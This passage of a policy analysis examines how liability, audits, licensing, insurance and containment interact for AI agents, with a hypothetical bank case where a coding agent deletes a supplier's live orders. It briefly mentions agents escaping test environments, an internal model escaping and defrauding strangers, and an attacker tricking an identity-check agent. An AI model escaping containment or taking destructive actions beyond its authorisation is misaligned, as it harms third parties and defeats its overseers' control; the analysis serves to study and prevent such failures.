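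The final law drops the liability shield. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the governor signed it alongside a law creating a state registry of AI auditors. The text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". Developers don't have to hire these organizations, which may charge market rates to the companies they assess as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

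If certification doesn't bring immunity, a lenient certifier has less to offer developers, but so does a strict one. Developers would have to want an audit for customers' trust, better insurance or useful evidence in court. The payment rule also leaves room for other kinds of dependence. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used model credits that OpenAI paid for.

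ARI describes three smaller shields that would be less harmful to victims than the original bill:

- **Limited by context:** the RISE Act, a federal bill from 2025, would protect developers when licensed professionals, such as doctors and engineers, use their AI systems and the systems make errors. The developers would have to publish detailed documentation, and the professionals would be responsible for the results.
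- **Limited by amount:** a certificate would cap the damages a developer could owe.
- **Limited by claimant:** customers who chose a certified agent couldn't sue its developer, but outsiders could.

A shield that covered only customers' claims would be best for the guesthouse owner, who never agreed to any risk. But it would offer developers little, because their contracts already restrict what customers can recover. To bring reluctant developers into the scheme, the shield would probably have to reduce outsiders' claims as well.

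### Whether a licence excuses harm

A company that must get permission to operate has a stronger argument for being able to rely on that permission. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wants frontier models to undergo tests like those for aircraft. Authorities would block or reverse the release of models that failed. This leaves open whether the developer of a model that passed would still be liable for harm the model later caused.

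For products other than AI, American law varies on whether federal approval protects companies from lawsuits. Courts have let people sue over aircraft designs that federal regulators approved, but the Supreme Court held in 2008 that federal approval of the riskiest medical devices blocks most lawsuits over their safety. Ball notes that many states also give companies a defence if their products complied with federal standards.

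Permission should count most when the authority examined the same risk that later caused the harm. That will be rare for agents. For example, an authority that approved the model behind the Lisbon agent would know nothing about the firm's payment card or its live server. The Senate Judiciary Committee distinguishes rules that set a floor, which leave companies responsible for dangers beyond the test, from rules that set a ceiling, which let companies do no more once they pass. There is no agreed safety test for general-purpose agents, so a ceiling would leave victims to bear the losses from whatever the test missed.

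Under the final version of SB 813, a good result in a voluntary audit doesn't excuse harm, and failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself create liability. A compulsory licence could be stricter about failures. If a firm operated without a licence or broke its conditions, the court could presume it was at fault, much as the EU's product liability rules presume a defect when a product breaks certain safety rules.

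Lawmakers could still allow a narrow defence for a risk that the authority had examined and accepted, provided the company had disclosed everything it knew. Applicants would then have a reason to report problems to the authority, since they could lose the defence if they concealed anything.

### Insurance and unclear or capped liability

The Lisbon firm has little reason to insure its agent if it expects a court to blame the developer, and the developer may expect the court to blame the firm. The administration's preference for lawsuits over new rules doesn't settle which of them is right.

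Uncertainty can also deter insurers. Ball describes how unpredictable liability in the 1980s left American vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers and day-care providers unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get it at all. Relying on lawsuits without specifying who pays could therefore reduce both the demand for AI insurance and its supply.

A cap on liability makes an insurer's losses easier to predict, but leaves victims to bear losses above the cap. If a certified agent did $50 million of damage to a group of hospitals and the law capped the developer's liability at $10 million, the developer and its insurer would together pay at most $10 million. The hospitals would bear the remaining loss of at least $40 million unless they could recover it from someone else.

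One of Ball's softer versions would do the reverse, protecting a developer against claims over misuse that caused less than, say, $500 million of property damage. Above that amount, the protection would disappear or become a presumption of reasonable care. If a criminal used the model to cause the hospitals' $50 million loss, the developer would owe nothing. If the loss were $2 billion and the protection had disappeared, a negligent developer could owe all of it, but insurers sell very little cover on that scale. This version keeps some deterrence for the worst disasters but leaves victims of smaller ones to seek compensation from the criminal.

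Lawmakers could reduce the uncertainty by naming who pays first, as Britain does with the insurers of self-driving cars. If they also want a cap on liability, they could require the industry to finance a fund for losses above it, similar to the second layer of American nuclear accident insurance.

### Containment, audits and liability

If the law requires an audit only before release, a dangerous model that its developer keeps inside the company never needs one. Amodei would partly avoid this problem by requiring tests for all models above a certain amount of computing power. A framework Anthropic published with his essay would also give evaluators access to a developer's most capable models.

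Ball favours regulating companies rather than individual models. The rules would cover everything a leading developer builds, for internal or public use, as well as its research practices and security. A company is easier to identify than a model that keeps changing. Ball points out that companies update models almost weekly, and that thresholds written before reasoning models appeared often failed to cover them.

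But Ball's scheme gives developers little reason to submit internal models for certification. The certificate protects a developer when other people misuse its model, and an internal model has no outside users. If an internal model escapes from a test and defrauds strangers, Ball would leave the developer fully liable. A certifier would therefore have to make access to internal models a condition of every certificate.

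Audits can weaken containment too, because examiners need access and each new test environment is another possible way for an agent to escape, as the breaches at Irregular showed. Outside examiners should have to meet the same isolation rules as the developer or work on the developer's own sealed systems.

Liability and containment usually support each other. The Hawley and Murphy bill, for example, would give developers a financial reason to limit their models' hacking skills. The two could conflict if officials ordered a shutdown while the Lisbon agent was halfway through moving the customer database, because a developer that expected its customers to sue might delay. The law could protect the developer against claims for losses caused by obeying the order, but not against claims over the failure that made the order necessary.

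### The stick, the carrot and the net

ARI's report sorts policies by how they use liability. The "stick" is an ordinary lawsuit. The "carrot" is immunity in return for audits or disclosure. The "net" is a no-fault fund, which pays victims whether or not anyone was careless.

One weakness of liability is that courts may blame the user. In February 2025, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 on eggs for a *Washington Post* reporter who had logged it into his grocery account but never authorised a purchase. If he sued, a court would have to decide how much of this was his fault. In four US states and the District of Columbia, a claimant who is even 1% to blame gets nothing. In another 33 states, claimants get nothing once their share of the blame reaches 50% or 51%, depending on the state. People who gave an agent too much access could easily lose under these rules.

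Offering immunity as an incentive works only for developers who want it. Those with little money or poor safety practices may stay out, and ARI doubts that the science of AI reliability is mature enough to justify immunity for those who join.

The net would help the guesthouse owner most. ARI suggests that a fund could cover business disruption caused by an agent's mistakes, so she might be compensated for her lost bookings, which negligence law would probably not cover. She would only need to show that the harm occurred and was of a type the fund covered. American precedents include the vaccine compensation programme, which has paid over $4 billion since the 1980s, and no-fault car insurance in 12 states.

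Nobody has enough data on agents' accidents to set developers' contributions to a shared fund accurately. Developers may also take less care if the fund pays for their mistakes, and a voluntary fund could lose its safest members. Suppose two careful developers each cause $1 million of claims a year, and a careless one causes $10 million. If they share the cost equally, each pays $4 million. The careful developers would save money by leaving, and the fund would depend on the careless one. Compulsory membership would prevent this, and basing contributions on each developer's record would give developers a reason to improve.

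ARI suggests giving immunity only to developers who both undergo outside audits and contribute to a compensation fund. A victim such as the guesthouse owner would lose her right to sue a certified developer but would get compensation instead. This is fairer than Ball's scheme, in which victims of misuse could be left with nothing. Audits could also produce standards that help the fund decide how much to pay and help courts judge the developers outside the scheme.

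ARI points to two existing arrangements as ways to preserve deterrence. No-fault car insurance still allows lawsuits over severe injuries. The federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays victims when the polluter can't or won't, then tries to recover the money from the polluter. A similar fund would suit agents well because the guesthouse owner could be paid quickly while the fund and the developer argued about fault.

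ARI proposes starting with small trials, such as a fund for unauthorised payments by financial agents above a minimum amount. The fund might refund the Lisbon firm's deposit on thirty hotel rooms, but the reporter's eggs probably cost too little to qualify. The report deliberately leaves out catastrophic harm, so its combination of instruments is meant for problems such as crashed websites and mistaken payments, not for agents that escape control.

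### The pairs compared

| Pair | How they help each other | How they conflict | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and liability | Audits give courts evidence and a standard of care | Companies avoid creating evidence against themselves | Protect prompt reports; penalise missing records |
| Certification and liability | Legal protection attracts developers to audits | Certifiers compete on leniency, and victims lose claims | Treat certificates as evidence; keep outsiders' right to sue |
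| Licence and liability | Breaking a licence condition can help to prove fault | Permission may become an excuse | Make the licence a minimum, with a narrow defence for disclosed risks |
| Insurance and liability | Liability creates demand, and insurance pays victims | Unclear rules deter buyers and insurers; caps leave victims with losses | Name who pays first; add a fund above any cap |
| Containment and liability | Liability rewards working limits | Fear of customers' claims may delay a shutdown | Protect companies that obey official orders |
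| Containment and audit | Auditors check the limits, and logs show whether they held | Internal models escape release-based audits; testing opens new routes out | Regulate the whole company; apply isolation rules to testers |
| Audit and licence | Audits show whether an applicant meets the conditions | An old audit may support a licence for a changed agent | Require a new audit after major changes |
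| Audit and insurance | Test results help insurers choose and price customers | Applicants may hide bad results | Make full disclosure a condition of cover |
| Licence and insurance | A licensing rule gives an insurer's refusal legal force | Each may rely on checks the other never made | Require separate, recorded checks |
| Licence and containment | A stop control lets the authority enforce a suspension | A licence needed only for release misses internal use | Require permission before risky internal use |
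| Insurance and containment | Spending and access limits reduce the largest possible claim | Insurers have little reason to reward measures that only reduce losses above the policy limit | Make those measures a legal requirement |

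## A worked case: one deployment, several classes of agent and three jurisdictions

The Lisbon firm has a single agent, but a large company may connect several agents of different classes and run them in countries with different rules. The following case and its figures are hypothetical, and the deployment is more ambitious than most real ones. The Gradient Institute consulted companies in mid-2026 for *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report to the Australian government. It found that companies rarely set out to make agents work together, and that agents that dealt with outsiders usually had narrow jobs and strict limits.

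### The deployment and the accident

A bank has its head office in Frankfurt and branches in Singapore and Boston. A dentist in Frankfurt asks it for a loan to buy a scanner from a supplier in Massachusetts. Four AI systems work on her request:

- The customer agent talks to the dentist and passes work to the other three. The bank built it on a US developer's model.
- The document reader extracts her income from her tax returns.
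- The purchasing agent belongs to a procurement firm in Frankfurt. It negotiates with the supplier and places the order.
- The coding agent connects the bank's payment system to the supplier's ordering system. The bank's technology team in Singapore manages it and has given it wide access.

The customer, purchasing and coding agents all use the same model. The accident happens in five steps:

1. The supplier gives the procurement firm a password for testing the connection, and the firm shares it with the bank. Nobody notices that the password also gives access to live orders.
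2. The purchasing agent tells the customer agent to clear the old test orders before the connection goes live.
3. The customer agent forwards the message to the coding agent.
4. The coding agent mistakes thousands of live orders for tests and deletes them.
5. The supplier's backup system copies the deletions, and its warehouse can't ship anything for three weeks.

The supplier spends $12 million restoring its systems and loses $28 million in sales, a total of $40 million. The bank's liability policy pays at most $10 million.

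The Gradient Institute's risk factors include three conditions behind this accident: the agents pass work on in free text, the receiving agent tends to assume somebody has authorised the request, and no agent checks the result against the overall task. One remedy is to make agents hand over work using a form with fixed fields. If the form had a field for the person who approved the deletion, the coding agent would have found it blank and could have stopped to ask.

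### Classifying the parts and the whole

The Gradient Institute sorts systems of agents by the minimum governance their operators share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations follow an agreed set of rules. In an open environment, there is no central authority, and participants can rely only on what they can verify about each other.

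The bank's own systems are under singular governance even though they use a US developer's model, because the Gradient Institute treats a company and its AI vendor as jointly deploying one agent. The purchasing agent moves the whole system to federated governance, assuming the bank and the procurement firm have agreed on rules. If the dentist uses a personal AI assistant to talk to the bank, the system may become open without the bank changing anything.

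Other schemes classify the same four systems quite differently. The autonomy levels below apply Interface's five-level scale.

| System | Autonomy | Purpose, under the EU AI Act | Governance | What it could damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document reader | Level 1, if it is an agent at all | High-risk if it helps to judge the dentist's creditworthiness, unless its task is narrow enough for an exemption | Singular | One loan application |
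| Customer agent | Level 3 | High-risk if it judges her creditworthiness | Singular | Customers' loans and data |
| Purchasing agent | Level 3 or 4 | Probably not high-risk | Federated | The value of its orders |
| Coding agent | Level 4 | Probably not high-risk | Singular | Every system it can log in to |
| The whole | No clear level | High-risk if it counts as one credit system | Federated or open | Everything the coding agent can reach |

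The document reader may not count as an agent because the Gradient Institute reserves that term for systems that plan, act, observe the result and repeat. Yet under the EU AI Act, it could face stricter rules than the coding agent, which can do far more damage. The Act singles out credit decisions because they affect people's access to money, but it does not single out connecting two ordering systems.

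According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. A coding agent mainly triggers transparency duties, plus cybersecurity law if its code goes into products. The EU's draft cybersecurity standard identifies open-ended code execution as a risk, but the bank would have to follow the Act's cybersecurity requirements only for a high-risk system.

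Classifying the four systems together doesn't settle the matter either. The coding agent falls under the high-risk rules if the bank treats all four as one credit system, but probably doesn't if the bank treats them separately. No single company put the whole system on the market, and the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents by early 2026.

### Duties before the accident

Much of what might have prevented the accident is voluntary, postponed or still a draft.

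| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Whom it binds | Relevance to the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: transparency | In force | Providers and deployers | The dentist must know she is dealing with AI |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | In force | The developer | Covers the model, with extra duties for the most powerful ones |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Providers and deployers | Would cover credit decisions |
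| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary | Nobody, legally | Recommends limits on the coding agent |
| US guidance on banks' models | In effect since April 2026 | Banks | Leaves out agentic AI |
| Massachusetts frontier AI rules | Draft | Developers of the largest models | Would not cover the bank |
| Federal liability and shutdown bills | Drafts | Mainly developers | None yet |

**European Union.** The AI Act doesn't define "agent". Nannini and colleagues explain that when an agent runs on another company's model, the developer is responsible for the model, and the companies that provide and deploy the agent are responsible for the finished system. The bank both provides and deploys its customer agent.

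The Act also covers AI systems whose output people use in the EU, wherever the provider is, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out. It therefore probably applies to the coding agent in Singapore, whose work supports a loan in Frankfurt. But this makes little practical difference unless the agent is high-risk.

The duties for credit systems, which include risk management, logging and human oversight, begin on 2 December 2027. They would mainly protect the dentist, for instance from an unfair refusal. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the oversight rules suit systems designed to work largely without people. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently comply if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace.

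They advise companies to start with a full inventory of each agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This is good advice even for a system that isn't high-risk. The bank's inventory would have included the supplier's ordering system, and someone might then have checked what the test password could open.

**Singapore.** IMDA published its framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It has four parts:

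1. Assess the risks in advance and limit what the agent can do.
2. Make named people accountable, and decide which actions need human approval.
3. Use technical controls, test the agent before release and monitor it afterwards.
4. Give users the information and training they need to use the agent responsibly.

This fits the accident better than the EU's rules do, because deleting another company's records is an obvious candidate for human approval, whatever the agent's official purpose. But the framework is voluntary, so Singapore's team could ignore it without penalty, though the bank would remain responsible under ordinary law. The framework's rule of thumb that an agent should have no wider permissions than the person who authorises it would also not have prevented the accident, because the engineer had the same password, which gave too much access.

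**United States.** The three main federal bank regulators updated their guidance on model risk in April 2026. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, although banks remain responsible for managing systems that the guidance doesn't cover, according to Joshi and colleagues. The Boston branch must therefore control its agents without federal guidance on how. The standards agency NIST has started but not finished its standards for agents.

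### The Massachusetts proposals

The supplier's home state may soon have some of the strictest rules in the country for AI developers. The Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026) reports that the state Senate passed an economic development package that included AI regulations on 24 July 2026. The AI chapter in the committee's version, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3178*, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU applies its extra duties for powerful models at a tenth of that level, so a developer whose model falls between the two thresholds would face those duties in Frankfurt but none under this chapter in Boston.

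Developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. An amendment, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), sets out three further duties:

- The developer publishes a risk report at least every 180 days, which also covers internal models that are much more capable than those it has released.
- An outside auditor checks every year that the developer is following its plan and the law.
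- Independent evaluators assess the dangers of its models at least every 120 days, with access to the most capable ones, and publish their findings.

The last two duties would begin on 1 January 2027 at the earliest. The evaluators would check compliance and say whether they disagreed with the developer's estimate of the risk.

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about the Massachusetts proposal. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Anthropic called it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI prefers a uniform standard based on the Illinois law, which requires only a yearly audit. OpenAI's head of state policy compared that audit to a car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart every few months.

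OpenAI also warns that the evaluations would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks. But the amendment doesn't require a developer to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, and the state couldn't use the findings to halt development. Any delay would come from the staff time the evaluations take or from a developer's reluctance to release a model just before a critical report, and a delay for the second reason would arguably be a benefit.

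None of this would help the supplier much. The rules would bind the developer but not the bank or the procurement firm. They concern accidents that kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause at least $1 billion of property damage. The draft counts intangible property, so deleted data might qualify, but the $1 billion threshold is 25 times the supplier's loss. Only the attorney general could seek the penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

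The amendment would have the attorney general study whether to license evaluators for smaller harms, including ordinary property damage. That study could eventually lead to rules that cover a case like this one.

The whole chapter may also fail to become law. A House member proposed a similar one in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562*, but the House passed its version of the package without any rules for frontier AI. Negotiators from the two chambers still hadn't reached agreement by 3 December (Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Bills that don't reach the governor by 5 January 2027 will expire, and the House majority leader doubts that legislators will finish all the outstanding ones (Lisinski (2026), in *Lower your expectations*). Governor Maura Healey left the AI rules out of her original proposal.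 In September she called for federal regulation instead (NewBostonPost (2026), in *Maura Healey Calls For Federal AI Guardrails ‘Before It’s Too Late’*).

### Who must report the accident

Banks have to report serious computer problems quickly, but the rules focus on damage to the bank and its customers.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Does it apply here? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's technology rules for banks | 1 hour after discovery | Probably not, unless the bank's operations or customers suffer |
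| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | 4 hours after the bank classifies the incident as major, and within 24 hours of discovery | Probably not, for the same reason |
| US incident rule for banks | 36 hours after the bank decides that the incident qualifies | Probably not, for the same reason |
| EU privacy law | Usually 72 hours | Only if the bank has lost or exposed personal data |
| EU AI Act: most powerful models | Without undue delay | Possibly, for the developer |
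| Massachusetts draft | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No; it isn't law, and the loss is too small |

Because the bank's own computers are working properly, it may have no duty to tell any bank regulator that its agent has shut down another company's warehouse. A sensible bank would report it anyway, since the same agent could damage the bank's systems next.

The developer is the party most likely to have a duty to report. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to tell the AI Office about serious incidents, which can include serious damage to property. But the developer may not learn of the accident unless the bank reports it, and it isn't clear that damage in Massachusetts would count.

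### Who can stop which agent

The supplier can act fastest by cancelling the password, but first it has to notice that an agent is deleting its orders. The bank can switch off the customer agent, the document reader and the coding agent, but it has no control over the purchasing agent, which may be sending the same careless instruction to the procurement firm's other clients. Only the procurement firm can stop that without the developer's help.

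The developer could disable all three agents by suspending the bank's and the procurement firm's accounts. It could also withdraw the model from everyone, but that would be far out of proportion to one bad password.

Officials have less direct control. Bank regulators in each country can order the bank to stop using an agent, but that power doesn't cover the procurement firm, which isn't a bank. The AI Act divides enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents blur this division, which could delay action. The proposed American power to order a shutdown isn't law, and it is meant for much larger emergencies.

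### Who pays, and in which court

The supplier would probably sue the bank in Massachusetts, where the damage happened and the bank has a branch. The bank might be able to move the case to a federal court in Boston, but that court would still apply Massachusetts negligence law. The claim against the procurement firm could be harder to bring there if the firm's contract with the supplier sends disputes to a court in Frankfurt. The supplier could then win nothing if the Boston court blamed the procurement firm and the Frankfurt court blamed the bank.

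Mohanty interviewed people in the industry and found that developers want responsibility to lie "closest to where the agentic action is being performed", which usually means with the deployer. Deployers reply that developers design the safeguards. India's central bank has suggested that banks should remain liable for any loss their customers suffer. That would be a clear rule for the dentist, but it wouldn't cover the supplier, who isn't a customer of the bank.

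As with the guesthouse, the supplier's negligence claim may depend on whether the court treats data as property. If it doesn't, Massachusetts's general rule against recovering purely financial losses could defeat the whole claim. A claim under the federal hacking law is also unlikely to succeed, because the coding agent used a valid password and nobody intended to break in. The supplier may itself be partly at fault for issuing that password and keeping a backup that copied every deletion.

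The table shows who would bear the $40 million in five possible outcomes, leaving out legal costs and any insurance the supplier has.

| Outcome | Bank's insurer | Bank | Procurement firm | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank is fully liable | $10m | $30m | $0 | $0 |
| The bank is liable, but the supplier is 25% at fault | $10m | $20m | $0 | $10m |
| The bank is fully liable, but its policy excludes AI | $0 | $40m | $0 | $0 |
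| Only the procurement firm is liable, and it has $5 million and no insurance | $0 | $0 | $5m | $35m |
| Nobody was careless, or the court doesn't treat data as property | $0 | $0 | $0 | $40m |

The $10 million policy limit makes no difference to the supplier in any of these cases, because the bank can pay the other $30 million itself. The supplier does worst when the bank isn't liable. Requiring the bank to buy a $40 million policy would therefore achieve very little. It would make more sense to require the procurement firm to buy cover, because it could not pay for a loss of this size itself.

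The bank could try to recover some of its money from the developer. If it pays $3 million a year for the model, and its contract has a liability cap like the one in OpenAI's standard terms, it could recover at most $3 million. A large bank might negotiate a higher cap.

Even if the bank pays the full $40 million, the dentist will probably get nothing for the income she loses while she waits for her scanner, and neither will the other customers who lose income because the agent deleted their orders. The EU's new product liability rules don't cover purely financial losses like these.

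### Where the rules conflict

Investigators need a complete log of what the agents told each other. Those messages may include details from the dentist's tax returns, and EU privacy law requires the bank to keep no more personal data than it needs. An American court, however, will expect the bank to preserve evidence once the bank can foresee a lawsuit. EU law allows companies to keep data for legal claims, which resolves much of the conflict after an accident. But the bank has to decide what to record before it knows whether there will be an accident.

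Joshi and colleagues' prototype is a partial solution. Its log records the rule behind each decision, the credentials involved and the version of the rules in force. It names the data fields used but omits their contents, so an investigator could see that an agent had used the dentist's income without seeing the amount. In this case, however, the vital evidence is the wording of the message about old test orders, which such a log might omit. The bank could store messages between agents separately, remove customers' details and delete the messages after a fixed period.

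**A US restriction could put the bank in breach of Singapore's rules.** Suppose American officials restricted the model to US nationals, as they did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. If the developer responded by suspending it for everyone, the bank would lose its customer agent in all three countries. Singapore allows a bank's critical systems no more than four hours of unscheduled downtime in any 12 months. If the bank relied on the agent enough to make it a critical system, even a one-day suspension would break that limit.

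Choosing which country to obey wouldn't solve the bank's problem, because the developer would have switched the model off. The bank would need a second model or enough trained staff to take over within hours. Regulators could reasonably require this backup before letting a bank depend on an agent for an essential service.

The Massachusetts draft tries to avoid duplicate state and federal incident reports. The attorney general would list federal reporting rules that are at least as strict as the state's, and a developer could follow one of those instead. Breaking that federal rule would then also violate state law. This option covers only incident reporting, so a developer might still have to go through separate state and federal audits.

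Congress could instead displace state rules altogether, as the draft Great American AI Act would for three years. The wording would matter to the supplier, because its negligence claim also depends on state law. A law aimed at state rules for AI developers could leave ordinary negligence claims alone, but a vague one would give the bank another argument for dismissing the case.

A regulator could test each of the four systems separately and pass them all. The document reader read the tax returns correctly, the purchasing agent found the right scanner, and the customer agent forwarded the message accurately. In a laboratory, the coding agent might flawlessly delete orders that really were test orders. The Gradient Institute argues that regulators and companies have to examine the system as a whole, because some failures come from the way agents interact.

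Small error rates also add up. If a request passes through five steps that each go right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, the chance that all five go right is 0.99⁵, or about 95%, so roughly one request in 20 will contain an error. Later agents may not catch it. The Gradient Institute cites a study of three agents working in sequence, in which a flawed plan at the start was the best predictor of failure and the later agents corrected few earlier mistakes. Agents that use the same model, as three do here, are also likely to miss the same errors.

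Mohanty describes a similar chain of failures in another hypothetical bank. One agent checks new customers' identities, and an attacker tricks it into accepting fake accounts. A second agent relies on those checks to approve loans, and a third sends the money abroad. Testing the loan agent alone would miss the problem, since its decisions would be reasonable if the customers were real.

### Where the rules overlap

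The bank doesn't need a separate safety programme for each country. The inventory that Nannini and colleagues recommend for EU law would also be a good first step under Singapore's framework, and the Boston branch could show it to American bank examiners. The inventory would have to include the procurement firm's agent, even though the bank doesn't control it.

There is also wide agreement on where to put the limits. Nannini and colleagues want companies to restrict an agent's permissions outside the model, so that a persuasive message can't remove the restrictions. Joshi and colleagues cite American and allied cybersecurity agencies, which recommend checking each of an agent's actions against the rules as it happens, instead of when the agent starts up. Using a password that opened only test orders would have followed all this advice and prevented the accident at almost no cost.

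### Four possible repairs

The simplest fix is to apply the strictest rule to the whole system, so that if any part is high-risk, every connected part would have to meet the high-risk standard. This would cover the coding agent and stop the bank from avoiding duties by splitting a system into pieces. But it would also burden harmless parts, and companies might respond by connecting fewer agents or hiding the connections. It also isn't always clear which rule is strictest, since one law may require more records and another fewer. This approach would work best for a few basic duties, such as having a stop control and a named person in charge of the whole system.

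Rules for individual actions would deal with this accident more directly. For example, the law could forbid an agent to delete records in another company's live system unless that company confirms the deletion. The rule would apply to both customer agents and coding agents, in Frankfurt or Singapore. Joshi and colleagues' software could enforce it by blocking the deletion until the agent presented a credential from the supplier, which would need a way to issue one.

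Their software can also rank rules that conflict. In one example, a company bans exports of regulated data, but an agent with a credential from a named compliance authority may export it. The bank could use the same method if a Massachusetts court demanded records that German privacy law protects. But someone would first have to decide which rule takes priority, and an engineer in Singapore has no authority to put an American court order above German law.

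A lead regulator could make some of those decisions. Bank supervisors already coordinate across borders, and the authority responsible for the bank's head office could receive one incident report, share it with the others and direct the response. That would save time while an agent was still running. However, a European bank supervisor has no power over an American AI developer, and it may care more about the bank's stability than about a supplier in Massachusetts. A lead regulator is therefore most useful for coordinating emergencies and should leave compensation to the courts.

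Under mutual recognition, each authority would accept another's audits or reports if the standards were equivalent. The Massachusetts clause on federal incident reports is a small example, and it usefully requires the attorney general to stop accepting a federal rule that no longer meets the state's standard. Recognition could save companies a great deal of duplicate work, but an American bank regulator can't offer an equivalent to the EU's high-risk rules while its own guidance leaves agents out.

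Rules for each action are the most promising way to prevent accidents like this, and mutual recognition could reduce the paperwork around them. Neither would ensure that the supplier is compensated if an accident still happened. Lawmakers could make the bank pay first for damage by any agent it connects to another company's systems, as Britain makes the insurer of a self-driving car pay first after a crash. The bank could then try to recover the money from the procurement firm and the developer. It has contracts with both and chose to accept their risks.
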